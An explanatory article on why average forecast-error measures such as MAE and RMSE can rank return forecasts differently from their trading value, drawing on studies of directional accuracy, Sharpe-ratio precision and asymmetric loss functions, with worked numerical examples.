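# Why forecast-error measures such as MAE and RMSE can select poor models for trading

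## Forecast errors, trading rules and how they can disagree

A return forecast predicts how much the price of an asset, such as a share or a currency, will change over a future period. Researchers usually judge forecasts by their error, which is how far the predicted change is from the actual one, and prefer the model with the smallest average error. Traders use the same forecasts to decide whether to buy, sell or stay out, and their profit or loss depends on that decision and how the price then moves. The model with the smallest average error can still lead to the worst trades.

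Researchers still commonly judge forecasts by average error. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, found 32 articles in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting* that summarised forecasting performance with an average score. Squared error appeared in 21 and absolute error in 10. Buczynski, Cuzzolin and Sahakian (2021), in *A review of machine learning experiments in equity investment decision-making*, reviewed 27 experiments on share markets, of which 12 reported some average error and nine reported how often the forecast had the direction right.

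### The measures

The return $r_t$ is the percentage change in price over period $t$. A point forecast $f_t$ is a single number for that return, issued in advance, where a fuller forecast would give probabilities for the whole range of outcomes. A loss function is a rule that turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty, lower being better. Over $n$ periods, the usual ones are

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|f_t-r_t|,\qquad \text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(f_t-r_t)^2,\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\text{MSE}}.$$

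MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average size of the forecast errors. MSE, the mean squared error, squares each error before averaging, so one error of 4 points counts as much as sixteen errors of 1 point. RMSE is the square root of MSE and has the same units as the return. Taking the square root preserves order, so MSE and RMSE rank models identically on the same data.

Directional accuracy, or the hit rate, is the share of periods in which the forecast has the same sign as the return. The sign strategy buys one unit when the forecast $f_t$ is positive and sells one unit short when it is negative, regardless of the forecast's size. A short seller sells a borrowed asset and buys it back later, profiting if the price falls. Before costs, the strategy earns the return $r_t$ when long and $-r_t$ when short.

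The Sharpe ratio measures a strategy's return relative to its risk. It is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns, usually expressed per year. A strategy that earns 8 per cent a year above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 16 per cent, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

### Four returns and two forecasters

Suppose an asset returns +2, -1, +3 and -2 per cent in four successive periods, and two forecasters predict it.

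| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | MAE | RMSE | Signs right | Sum of trading returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | +2 | -1 | +3 | -2 | | | | |
| Forecaster A | -0.1 | +0.1 | -0.1 | +0.1 | 2.1 | 2.22 | 0 of 4 | -8 |
| Forecaster B | +5 | -4 | +6 | -5 | 3.0 | 3.00 | 4 of 4 | +8 |

A's misses are 2.1, 1.1, 3.1 and 2.1 points, which average 2.1. B misses by exactly 3 points every time. Both error measures therefore favour A, whose forecasts put the trader on the losing side in every period. (A forecast of zero throughout would beat them both, with an MAE of 2.0.)

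Multiplying out the square shows where the ranking comes from:

$$(f-r)^2=r^2-2fr+f^2.$$

The first term depends only on the market and averages 4.5 for both forecasters. The middle term depends on direction, since $fr$ is positive when forecast and return share a sign. For A it adds only 0.4, because forecasts of a tenth of a point make every product small, and the last term adds 0.01, for a total of 4.91. For B the middle term subtracts 21 because B gets the direction right, but the last term adds 25.5 because its forecasts are large, for a total of 9.

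B gets the direction right but exaggerates the size. Halving all of B's forecasts would reduce the MAE from 3 to 0.5 without changing any trades. An analyst who knew about the exaggeration could correct for it, but a ranking by MAE or RMSE alone would not reveal it.

The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits*, a case study for university teachers, gives a more extreme example, using two artificial sets of 100 forecasts with MSEs of 11.22 and 44,557.97. It applies a test by Pesaran and Timmermann of whether forecasts can predict the direction of change. If they cannot, the test statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond about 2 are rare. Only the high-error set shows significant ability to predict direction, with a score of 10.05 against 0.75 for the low-error set.

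Buczynski and his co-authors did something similar with real prices. They took 253 daily values of the FTSE 100, the index of large British shares, from 2018 and adjusted four sets of forecasts so that each missed the index by 5 per cent on average. Directional accuracy was 100, 100, 47 and 57 per cent. Directional accuracy also depends on how the analyst calculates it. The two perfect scores came from forecasts that were always 5 per cent too high or always 5 per cent too low, and they make sense if each forecast is compared with the previous forecast. A trader who instead compared the forecast that was always 5 per cent too high with today's actual price would expect a large rise almost every day, and would always buy.

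### Training, selection and final evaluation

A loss can be used at three points in a forecasting project. The fitting procedure reduces the training loss when it sets the model's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The selection loss, computed on held-back data, is used to decide which hyperparameters to use (settings fixed before training, such as the number of neurons), when to stop training, and which of several models to keep. The final evaluation should be out-of-sample, on data used for neither training nor selection.

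An analyst can train a model with one loss and select it with another without noticing. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, the user sets the training loss inside the model and the selection loss through a separate parameter of the hyperparameter search. If the user leaves that parameter unset, the search uses the model's default score, which for regression models is R-squared. Because R-squared ranks models exactly as squared error does, an analyst who trains on absolute error can unintentionally select on squared error. Scikit-learn's guide *Metrics and scoring* recommends using the same loss for training and evaluation, and using the business context's scoring function if one already exists.

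An unsuitable loss affects trading differently depending on the stage at which it is used. In training, it can push the parameters towards values that trade badly, though later selection on profit may still reject the resulting model. In selection, it can discard a good trading model. If A and B above were two candidates on held-back data, selecting on MAE would keep A and discard B. In final evaluation, it doesn't change the model's trades, but it misleads whoever decides whether to use the model.

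Final evaluation can also become model selection if researchers compare several configurations on the test data. Buczynski et al. found that this happened in 15 of the 27 experiments they reviewed, with a median of five configurations and a mean of 70.7. In those 15, the researchers almost always presented the best configuration as the main result.

### The mean, the median and a skewed return

MAE and MSE weight large misses differently, and they are also minimised by different forecasts. The conditional mean and conditional median are the mean and median of the next return's probability distribution, given everything known today. Gneiting sets out the standard result that the conditional mean minimises expected squared error and the conditional median minimises expected absolute error.

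The expected squared error $E(f-r)^2$ is smallest when the forecast $f$ equals the mean of the outcome $r$, because its derivative with respect to $f$, $2(f-E(r))$, is zero there. Raising the forecast slightly increases the absolute error for every outcome below it and reduces the error by the same amount for every outcome above it. This lowers the expected absolute error as long as more than half of the probability lies above the forecast, so the minimum is at the median.

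Gneiting's simulation shows that an informed forecaster can score worse than a constant forecast when the forecast and the loss do not match. He generated 100,000 daily values of a volatile, strongly skewed asset. One forecaster, the statistician, knows the process and always reports the true conditional mean. Another, the pessimist, reports 0.05 every day. The statistician has a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). With the same knowledge, the statistician could have reduced the absolute error to 0.86 by reporting the conditional median.

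For trading, the awkward case is a mean and a median on opposite sides of zero. Skouras (1998), in *Risk Neutral Forecasting*, gives an example. An asset returns +10 per cent with probability 0.2 and -0.1 per cent with probability 0.8, independently each period. The median is -0.1 per cent. The mean is

$$0.2\times 10-0.8\times 0.1=+1.92\text{ per cent}.$$

The expected absolute error is 3.23 points for a forecast of the mean and 2.02 for a forecast of the median. The median forecast also has the right sign 80 per cent of the time, but a trader who followed it would sell short every period and lose an average of 1.92 per cent a period. RMSE favours the better forecast for trading here, at about 4.04 for the mean against 4.52 for the median. Real returns are seldom this lopsided, but over short periods their mean and median are both close to zero, so a small amount of skew is enough to give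 them opposite signs.

### The defence of squared error

That example is a special case of a general argument in favour of squared error, and the argument is a good one. Suppose a trader knows the true conditional mean $m$ of the next return, cares only about average profit and pays no costs. A position of size $w$, negative for a short position, earns $wm$ on average. The best choice is the largest permitted long position when $m$ is positive and the largest permitted short position when $m$ is negative. Since the conditional mean is also the forecast that minimises expected squared error, a model that truly reached that minimum would put the trader on the right side every time. (The right side is the one with the higher expected profit; the return itself can still go the other way.)

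Squared error can mislead a trader only if the model is imperfect, the sample is finite, gains and losses pay unequally, trading costs money, or the trader dislikes risk.

Forecasting models are usually imperfect, but Skouras proves that any forecast with the same sign as the conditional mean is just as good for this trader as the mean itself. A model can therefore be badly wrong about the size of returns without harming the trader's decisions. In his example the expected return is $x_2(x_1-0.5)^3$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are observed in advance and $x_2$ is always positive. The analyst wrongly uses the straight line $c+0.1x_1$ and can adjust only $c$. Setting $c=-0.05$ gives a forecast that changes sign at $x_1=0.5$, exactly where the true mean does. Least squares instead chooses $c$ to minimise squared error, which can give a very different value. For example, if $x_1$ is standard normal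 and $x_2$ is independent of it with an average of 1, least squares sets $c=-1.625$. The forecast is then positive only when $x_1$ exceeds 16.25, which in practice never happens. The trader sells short in every period and is on the wrong side in the 31 per cent of periods when $x_1$ is above 0.5.

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, explain why a smaller squared error need not help a particular decision. Consider an investor who buys whenever the forecast exceeds some threshold $\theta$, which could be the cost of the deal. If $\theta$ lies between the forecast and the outcome, the investor makes the wrong choice and forgoes or loses $|r-\theta|$. Adding up that regret over every possible threshold gives half the squared error:

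$$(f-r)^2=2\int_{\min(f,r)}^{\max(f,r)}|r-\theta|\,d\theta.$$

Squared error therefore gives equal weight to every threshold, while the sign strategy uses only the threshold at zero. In the first period of the four-return example, A forecasts -0.1 and the return is +2. Zero lies between them, so A's forecast leads to a wrong trade. B forecasts +5, and its whole penalty comes from thresholds between +2 and +5, which the sign strategy does not use.

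An investor who can only buy or stay out, and who pays 3 points per purchase, would do better with A. The investor loses 1 point by following B, which means buying in periods 1 and 3, and nothing by following A, which means never buying. Trading costs have reversed the ranking of the two forecasters. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) contains a similar case, in which one forecaster is better for users with a threshold below about 8 and a rival is better for those with a higher one.

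Estimating a model from limited data reduces trading profit even when the model is correctly specified. Skouras simulated returns from a simple process fitted to IBM's share price, estimated a correctly specified model 10,000 times, and compared ordinary least squares with a method that maximises trading profit directly. With 200 observations, least squares captured about 70 per cent of the expected profit available to someone who knew the true parameters; with 2,000 observations, it captured about 85 per cent. The profit-maximising method did 1.6 per cent better than least squares in the small sample and 1.5 per cent worse in the large one. Most of the shortfall came from estimation noise, which changing the loss function did little to reduce. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) add a theoretical reason for caution about fitting models directly to profit. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*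 shows that when a decision's payoff is linear in the choice, as a trading position's is, predicting first and deciding afterwards can approach the best achievable result significantly faster than fitting the model to the decision.

Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, considers the loss functions that the conditional mean minimises, including squared error. These losses always rank two forecasts the same way if both models are correct, neither contains estimation error, and one forecaster knows everything the other knows. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on which loss the analyst chooses. The same is true of the choice between MSE and MAE, even when the variable has a symmetric distribution and its mean and median coincide.

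The argument also fails when traders are risk-averse. A risk-averse trader takes a smaller position on a volatile day than on a calm one with the same expected return, and so needs to know how uncertain the next return is. A point forecast of the return, however accurate, does not contain that information.

### How precise is a Sharpe ratio?

Judging models by their trading results avoids some of these problems and brings in another, because trading results are very noisy. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how noisy. If returns are independent of each other and all come from the same normal distribution, a Sharpe ratio $S$ measured per period over $n$ periods has a standard error of about

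$$\sqrt{\frac{1+S^2/2}{n}}.$$

To get the annual figure with $q$ periods a year and $T$ years of data, set $n=qT$ and multiply both the ratio and its standard error by $\sqrt{q}$. The $q$ cancels out of the error. What remains is $\sqrt{(1+S^2/2)/T}$, and for daily data $S$ is so small that this is practically

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

The standard error of an estimated annual Sharpe ratio is 1 after one year of trading, 0.5 after four years and about 0.32 after ten. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years before its expected result is two standard errors above zero. Switching from monthly to daily data barely helps, because the standard error depends on the number of years. For the difference between two strategies' Sharpe ratios, the standard error is roughly $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)/T}$, where $T$ is the number of years and $\rho$ is the correlation between their returns.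 A given difference is therefore easier to detect between strategies that hold similar positions than between unrelated ones.

Fat tails and negative skew (occasional large losses) increase the standard error of the Sharpe ratio. Marcos López de Prado's slides for QWAFAFEW (2017), a society of quantitative investors, reproduce the formula. With daily data the effect is usually modest. For an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, a skewness of -1 and a kurtosis of 10 raise the standard error by about 3.5 per cent. Dependence between successive returns can cause larger errors, because it invalidates the multiplication by $\sqrt{q}$. Lo found that this multiplication could overstate a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio by as much as 65 per cent.

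The formula also applies to a strategy chosen before the test. If five strategies with unrelated returns and no skill each run for four years, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.58 on average.

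## Interest-rate forecasts: error measures against profits in 1991

Companies pay for professional economic forecasts, although a naive model that anyone can run for free often does about as well by RMSE or MAE. In *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, Leitch and Tanner (1991) asked why profit-maximising firms keep buying these forecasts. They answered that these error measures may have little to do with the profit a forecast brings in.

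The usual naive model is the no-change forecast, which says that the next value of an interest rate will equal the current one. Economists often compare other forecasts with it using Theil's U, which Stekler (2010), in *Perspectives on Evaluating Macroeconomic Forecasts*, defines as the RMSE of the forecast divided by the RMSE of the naive model. A value below 1 means that the forecast had the lower RMSE. A U of 0.98 is only a 2% reduction, which looks too small to be worth paying for.

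Leitch and Tanner tested their answer on forecasts of Treasury-bill rates, the interest rates on short-term US government debt. They calculated the profits a trader would have earned from the forecasts and compared them with the error measures. A bill's price falls when its interest rate rises, so a trader buys when expecting lower rates and sells when expecting higher ones. One of their trading rules resembled the one Dorfman and McIntosh (1997) later used in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*. The trader holds one contract long while the forecast is for a higher price and one short while it is for a lower price, and trades only when the predicted direction changes.

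Profit had no significant correlation with RMSE. Dorfman and McIntosh add that the correlation often had the wrong sign, with larger errors accompanying larger profits. Average absolute error did little better, but directional accuracy had a strong and significant correlation with profit. Figlewski and Urich had found something similar in 1983 with forecasts of the money supply, as had Hein and Spudeck in 1988 with forecasts of the federal funds rate, at which US banks lend to each other overnight.

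### How a small gain in accuracy can be worth money

An artificial interest rate makes the puzzle easier to see. Suppose the rate moves by half a percentage point every period, up or down. Each forecaster always predicts a move of the same size $c$ and gets the direction right with probability $h$. A trader who follows the forecast gains half a point when it is right and loses half a point when it is wrong, so the average profit is $P=0.5(2h-1)$. Expanding the squared error as in the previous section gives

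$$\text{MSE}=0.25-2cP+c^2.$$

| Forecaster | Direction right | Size of predicted move | MAE | RMSE | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | none predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Guesser | 50% | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0 |
| C | 60% | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| D | 60% | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| E | 70% | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Forecaster C has a Theil's U of 0.98 and still earns a fifth of what perfect foresight would earn. C could not achieve a lower RMSE with this hit rate, because the MSE is smallest when $c=P$, where it is only $P^2$ below that of the no-change forecast. Profit rises in proportion to $P$, but the reduction in MSE rises in proportion to $P^2$. If C's hit rate fell to 55 per cent and C halved the size of the predictions to match, the profit would halve, but the reduction in MSE would shrink from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. In a market that is hard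 to predict, a forecaster with useful skill will therefore have almost the same RMSE as the no-change forecast.

That would explain why firms pay for forecasts that barely beat a naive model. To explain the lack of correlation between error and profit, forecasters must also differ in the size of the moves they predict. If everyone used the same $c$, MSE would rank them exactly by profit. But D makes the same trades as C with a much larger RMSE, and E has both the largest RMSE and the largest profit. If the more skilful forecasters also predicted larger moves, the group would show the wrong-signed correlation that Dorfman and McIntosh describe, though chance could also produce it in a small group.

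### Error and profit when nobody can forecast

Acar (1993), in *Economic evaluation of financial forecasting*, worked out how strongly error and profit should correlate in theory. He assumed that returns are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, so that no forecast has any skill and every trading rule has an expected profit of zero. Individual trades still win or lose, and Acar asked whether the winning periods tend to be the ones with small errors. If $v$ is the variance of the forecast divided by the variance of the return, the correlation between profit and squared error in the same period is

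$$-\frac{2\sqrt{v}}{\sqrt{\pi}\,(1+v)}.$$

In the expanded squared error, $r^2 - 2fr + f^2$, only $-2fr$ depends on whether the trade makes money. The terms $r^2$ and $f^2$ add variation to the error that is unrelated to profit.

The correlation is strongest when $v=1$, at -0.564 for squared error. For absolute error Acar gets -0.587. But return forecasts usually vary much less than returns do. If the forecast's standard deviation is a tenth of the return's, the formula gives -0.11, and squared error accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in profit. The weakest correlation in Acar's table is -0.002, for a trading rule based on a 100-period moving average of prices. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because he scores the rule's raw signal as if it were a forecast, and the signal's variance is more than 300,000 times that of the return.

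The correlation between directional accuracy and profit is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, regardless of the forecast. Profit depends only on whether the forecast gets the direction right and on the size of the move.

Acar's correlations follow one forecaster from period to period, whereas Leitch and Tanner compared summary statistics for whole sets of forecasts. But Acar finds the same pattern in a market where forecasting is impossible. A lucky run raises directional accuracy and profit together, so a high correlation between them over the same periods follows largely from how they are calculated. It does not show that a forecaster with high past directional accuracy will make money next year, which is what a buyer of forecasts needs to know.

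Acar also objects to Leitch and Tanner's conclusion that profits may not be related to the size of the forecast error. He says they should have written that the two may not be *linearly* related. If returns follow a Gaussian process (any set of returns is jointly normal) and the forecaster is linear, minimising expected squared error also maximises expected profit.

A wrong model can come close to the minimum squared error and still lose much of the attainable profit. In one of Acar's examples, returns contain a slow trend that accounts for 3 per cent of their variance and lasts five days on average. An analyst who assumes 1 per cent and 40 days has a squared error only 0.10 per cent above the minimum but loses 35.1 per cent of the attainable profit. If the trend really lasts 40 days and the analyst assumes five, the excess error is six times as large, at 0.60 per cent, but the loss of profit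 is smaller, at 23.6 per cent.

Leitch and Tanner's evidence does not support their suggestion that, if their results were robust, least-squares regression might be inappropriate for many studies of economic behaviour. They evaluated finished forecasts, and a measure that ranks those poorly can still be a reasonable training loss. In Skouras's simulations of a correctly specified model, fitting to profit instead of by least squares brought little or no gain.

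### The 1995 study of GNP forecasts

Leitch and Tanner returned to the puzzle in *Professional economic forecasts* (1995), using forecasts of gross national product (GNP), the total income of a country's residents. Twenty years of evaluations had mostly found professional forecasts little better than a forecast of no change or an ARIMA model, which extrapolates a series from its own past. Leitch and Tanner scored the forecasts by directional accuracy instead, and the professional forecasts beat these cheaper alternatives. They again found no systematic relationship between directional accuracy and the usual error measures.

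Leitch and Tanner did not measure profits from GNP forecasts. They used directional accuracy because it had correlated with profit for interest rates, but whether it captures the value of a GNP forecast equally well is an open question. Stekler accepts profit as a test of financial-market forecasts but not of macroeconomic ones, because there is no generally accepted way to calculate what macroeconomic forecasts are worth to policy makers. He makes an exception where the policy maker's decision rule is known.

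GNP also grows in most quarters, which makes a high hit rate easy to get. Stekler reproduces a table of 139 Federal Reserve forecasts of current-quarter inflation and growth in gross domestic product (GDP), a measure similar to GNP. The forecasts got the sign of GDP growth right 127 times, or 91 per cent. Someone who predicted growth every time would have been right 118 times, or 85 per cent. The Federal Reserve did better because it identified 15 of the 21 contractions.

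### One forecast, many users

Fildes (1992) reviewed the Treasury-bill paper for the *International Journal of Forecasting*. In *Forecasting and loss functions*, Fildes and Makridakis (1988) had defended judging forecasts without matching the loss function to the forecasts' use. They argued that matching is impractical because people put a single forecast to many uses, and they saw little evidence that it would change which methods performed best.

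The Treasury-bill results count against the second claim, at least for traders, but the first claim holds up better. A bond trader and a company planning its borrowing may buy the same interest-rate forecast, but the company needs to know how far rates will move as well as in which direction.

Dorfman and McIntosh suggested that each user should work out the value of a forecast from their own trading rule and attitude to risk. They used daily prices of corn and soybean futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a crop at a set price on a later date. For each day $t$ they generated an artificial forecast

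$$f_t=\text{sign}\big[(p_t-p_{t-1})(d-u_t)\big],$$

where $p_t$ is the price and $u_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This gives the true direction with probability $d$ and the wrong one otherwise. They traded one contract on the forecasts for 250 days, charged $50 for each round trip of buying and selling, and repeated the year 5,000 times to estimate the mean and variance of the profit $\pi$. From these they calculated the certainty equivalent,

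$$\text{CE}=E(\pi)-\frac{\phi}{2}\,\text{Var}(\pi),$$

which is the guaranteed sum that the trader would find as attractive as the risky profit. A larger $\phi$ means a more risk-averse trader. For 1988 and a trader who hardly minds risk ($\phi=0.000001$), a year of forecasts had these values:

| Directional accuracy | Corn | Soybeans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | -$6,181 | -$6,280 |
| 55% | -$1,699 | $6,421 |
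| 60% | $2,503 | $18,775 |
| 70% | $11,061 | $44,474 |
| 80% | $19,693 | $69,350 |

Forecasts that are right half the time change direction on about 125 of the 250 days. At $50 each, those switches cost about $6,250, nearly the whole loss in the first row. Forecasts that are right 55 per cent of the time lose money in corn and make money in soybeans, where a correct call earned much more. A trader therefore needs to know the size of the price moves and the cost of trading, as well as the hit rate, to judge what a forecast is worth.

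### Choosing a hog-price forecast by its past record

Dorfman and McIntosh also tested whether a forecaster's past score helps in choosing which forecaster to follow next, which correlations over the same periods cannot show. They used quarterly hog-price forecasts from three sources: an economic model, a time-series model and experts at the University of Missouri. In each of 64 quarters from 1977 to 1992, they traded one contract on the forecast from whichever source had the best score over the previous four quarters. Choosing by MSE earned an average of $341 a quarter, while choosing by past profit earned $669 and choosing by certainty equivalent earned between $669 and $911, depending on $\phi$.

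Dorfman and McIntosh conclude that MSE is far inferior, but 64 quarters are not enough to be sure. The standard deviation of profit was $2,000 to $2,200, so each average profit has a standard error of roughly $260. The $328 gap between choosing by profit and choosing by MSE would be at least two standard errors only if the two sets of quarterly profits had a correlation of about 0.8 or more.

The advantage of certainty equivalent over plain past profit is even weaker, appearing only when $\phi$ is 0.0005 or higher. In their corn and soybean work, Dorfman and McIntosh had treated 0.0001 as about the highest level of risk aversion likely among futures traders, and at that value the two methods earn exactly the same.

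### Few forecasters and particular trading rules

The Treasury-bill result has a similar problem with precision, because the precision of a correlation across forecasters depends on how many forecasters there are. With ten independent forecasters, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so a true correlation of 0.4 would usually go undetected. Forecasters of the same interest rate also read the same news and make many of the same mistakes, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasters would.

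The result also depends on how the trader uses the forecasts. Suppose a trader takes a position $w=f/k$, in proportion to the forecast, and counts the risk of any position as a cost of $\frac{k}{2}w^2$. The trader's payoff after that cost is

$$\frac{fr}{k}-\frac{f^2}{2k}=\frac{r^2-(f-r)^2}{2k}.$$

The term $r^2$ is the same for every forecaster, so the forecaster with the lowest MSE now has the highest average payoff. In the artificial example, E would become the worst choice, because such a trader would bet far too much on E's exaggerated predictions. Squared error is a good way to choose a forecaster for traders who stake more on a bigger predicted move, but a poor one for traders who use only the sign of a forecast.

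Later researchers have found a weak link between accuracy and profit in other markets too. *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading* (2015) covers 45 currency pairs, and profit again correlated more strongly with directional accuracy than with the size of the error. But forecasting the right direction was neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade, because a currency trader also pays or receives the difference between two countries' interest rates, which can outweigh a small move in the exchange rate.

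Cenesizoglu and Timmermann (2012), in *Do return prediction models add economic value?*, compared a large set of models of stock returns. Many had a higher out-of-sample squared error than a model that assumed a constant average return above the risk-free rate, but still improved an investor's portfolio decisions. However, models with better statistical performance generally added more economic value.

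## Unequal gains and losses: when the smaller error gives the worse trade

A trader who is right most of the time can still lose money if the losing trades cost more than the winning ones earn. The trader needs to know how likely a gain is and how likely it has to be for the trade to be worth making. *Economic and statistical measures of forecast accuracy* (Granger and Pesaran, 2000) argued that economists should evaluate forecasts together with the decisions that depend on them. Weather forecasters already did this, but economic forecasting textbooks hardly mentioned it.

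### When a trade is worth making

Granger and Pesaran illustrate the problem with a choice between two actions when the world can turn out in one of two ways. For a trader, the price rises or falls, and the trader buys or stays out. Suppose that buying gains $G$ if the price rises, loses $L$ if it falls, and costs $c$ either way, while staying out earns nothing. If $p$ is the probability of a rise, buying earns on average $pG-(1-p)L-c$. This is positive only when

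$$p>\frac{L+c}{G+L}.$$

With $G=1$, $L=3$ and $c=0.1$, the threshold is $3.1/4$, or 77.5 per cent. A forecaster who is right 60 per cent of the time should stay out, because each purchase would lose 0.7 on average. If gains and losses were both 1, the threshold would be 55 per cent and the same forecaster could trade at a profit.

Minimising MAE leads to the wrong trade here, as it did for Skouras's skewed return. With a 60 per cent chance of a rise, the forecast that minimises MAE is the median return of +1, so a trader who follows it buys. The forecast that minimises RMSE is the mean of -0.6, which would keep the trader out.

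RMSE suits this rule because $pG-(1-p)L$ is the mean return, and the rule is to buy when the mean return exceeds the cost. Unequal gains and losses therefore do not make squared error misleading if they are part of the return itself, but they can if the trader's payoff differs from the return. Suppose a share is equally likely to rise 10 per cent or fall 9 per cent, and the trader pays 20 per cent tax on gains with no relief for losses. The mean return is +0.5 per cent, so a perfect forecast of it would lead the trader to buy, but the trader would lose an average of 0.5 per cent after tax.

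An older version of this decision comes from weather forecasting. In *Predictability and economic value*, a user who fears ice on the road can pay $C$ for protection or risk losing $L$. Protection is worth buying when the probability of ice exceeds $C/L$, so users with different values of $C/L$ can rightly act differently on the same forecast. Granger and Pesaran also link the Kuipers score, an accuracy measure from weather forecasting, to the market-timing tests used in finance. In an earlier paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation* (1996), they proposed judging forecasts by their average realised value to the decision maker.

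Fixed values of $G$ and $L$ are a simplification because some price moves are much larger than others. *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* (2011) therefore recommends scoring directional forecasts by the size of each move as well as its sign. The scoring method can change how real forecasters are rated. In *Categorical Forecasts and Non-Categorical Loss Functions*, exchange-rate forecasters surveyed by the ifo Institute, a German research institute, did better under loss functions that considered more than direction. That would happen if they tended to be right about the larger moves.

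### Forecasts that lean towards the cheaper mistake

A forecaster can build the unequal costs into the forecast instead of applying a threshold to a probability. In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969, reprinted in 2001), Granger observed that the costs of errors in economics and management are unlikely to be quadratic and are often asymmetric. He suggested adding a constant to the usual forecast to shift it towards the less costly kind of mistake. He called this method useful but suboptimal, and proved that under fairly general conditions a symmetric loss needs no such constant.

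The simplest asymmetric loss is a straight line on each side of zero, with different slopes. Economists call it linlin. If the return $r$ turns out above the forecast $f$, the penalty is $a$ per point of error; if it turns out below, the penalty is $b$ per point. Raising the forecast slightly saves $a$ per point whenever the return lies above it and costs $b$ per point whenever the return lies below it. At the best forecast these balance:

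$$a\,P(r>f)=b\,P(r\le f),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(r\le f)=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The best forecast is therefore a quantile, the value that the return falls below with a given probability. When the slopes are equal, this quantile is the median, as with MAE.

If forecasting too high is penalised three times as heavily as forecasting too low ($a=1$, $b=3$), the best forecast is the 25th percentile. It is positive exactly when the probability of a positive return exceeds 75 per cent. That is also the threshold $L/(G+L)$ for a trader who gains 1, loses 3 and pays no trading costs, so this trader could buy whenever the 25th percentile is positive. The forecast that minimises MAE is positive whenever the probability exceeds 50 per cent, which is far below the 75 per cent this trader needs.

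### Bias that moves with volatility

Granger's constant is the right correction when forecast errors are normally distributed with a fixed variance. The variance of financial returns changes over time, and *Optimal Prediction under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) derives the correction for that case. When the next return is normally distributed given what the forecaster knows today, the correction depends on the loss function and today's variance.

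For linlin loss, the best forecast is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, and for the 25th percentile the multiple is -0.674. Take a mean return of 0.4 per cent. On a calm day with a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent, the best forecast is +0.06 per cent. On a volatile day with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, it is -0.27 per cent. The expected return is the same on both days, but the trader should buy only on the calm one. (The example is generous to the trader. The mean daily return on a share index is usually only a few hundredths of its standard deviation, and with these payoffs the trader would almost never buy.)

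Christoffersen and Diebold also solve the problem for LINEX loss, which is roughly linear on one side of zero and roughly exponential on the other. Writing $e=r-f$ and leaving out a constant multiplier, the loss is

$$\exp(ae)-ae-1.$$

A buyer suffers when the return falls short of the forecast, so $a$ should be negative. With $a=-1$ and returns in per cent, a return 2 points below the forecast costs 4.39 and a return 2 points above it costs 1.14. If the return is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected loss is

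$$\exp\!\left(a(\mu-f)+\tfrac{1}{2}a^2\sigma^2\right)-a(\mu-f)-1.$$

Its derivative with respect to $f$ is zero when the exponent is zero, which gives

$$f=\mu+\frac{a\sigma^2}{2}.$$

If the calm and volatile days above are equally common, the average variance is 0.625. A forecaster who used this average every day would subtract 0.3125 from the mean.

| Forecast | Calm day | Volatile day | LINEX loss, calm | LINEX loss, volatile | RMSE over both |
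|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.40 | +0.40 | 0.133 | 0.649 | 0.79 |
| Mean with constant bias | +0.09 | +0.09 | 0.142 | 0.519 | 0.85 |
| Mean with moving bias | +0.28 | -0.10 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.87 |

RMSE ranks the three forecasts in the opposite order to their average LINEX loss. On calm days, the forecast with a constant bias does worse than the one with no bias, because it corrects for a risk that is mostly absent. Christoffersen and Diebold found more generally that the plain mean has a smaller expected loss than the forecast with a constant bias when volatility is low enough.

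LINEX loss has a natural meaning for a trader. With $a=-\phi$, the best forecast is $\mu-\phi\sigma^2/2$, which is the certainty equivalent of holding one unit. Dorfman and McIntosh applied the same formula to crop futures. A trader who buys when the LINEX forecast is positive therefore buys only when the expected return makes up for the risk. A negative forecast means only that the trader should not buy. The sign strategy would sell short on the volatile day, which is worse than not trading because the short position has a certainty equivalent of $-0.4-0.5=-0.9$.

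The answer also depends heavily on $a$. With $a=-0.5$ instead of -1, the volatile-day forecast becomes +0.15 and the trader buys. The LINEX formula also doesn't carry over to returns with fat tails. If returns follow a Student's t distribution, a common model for them, the expected LINEX loss is infinite for every forecast. The linlin result is more robust because it requires only the right quantile of the return distribution, whatever its shape.

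Changing the forecast helps little if the analyst then picks models by RMSE, which would discard the biased forecasts. In *Further Results on Forecasting and Model Selection under Asymmetric Loss* (1996), the same two economists proposed a framework for selecting models under the relevant loss as well.

### One distribution for many users

A forecast designed for one trader's payoffs can be useless to another, which was part of Fildes and Makridakis's case for general-purpose error measures. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, argued instead that the conditional mean is the best forecast only in a very limited class of situations, and that econometricians generally need to provide the whole conditional distribution. Each user can then apply their own payoffs.

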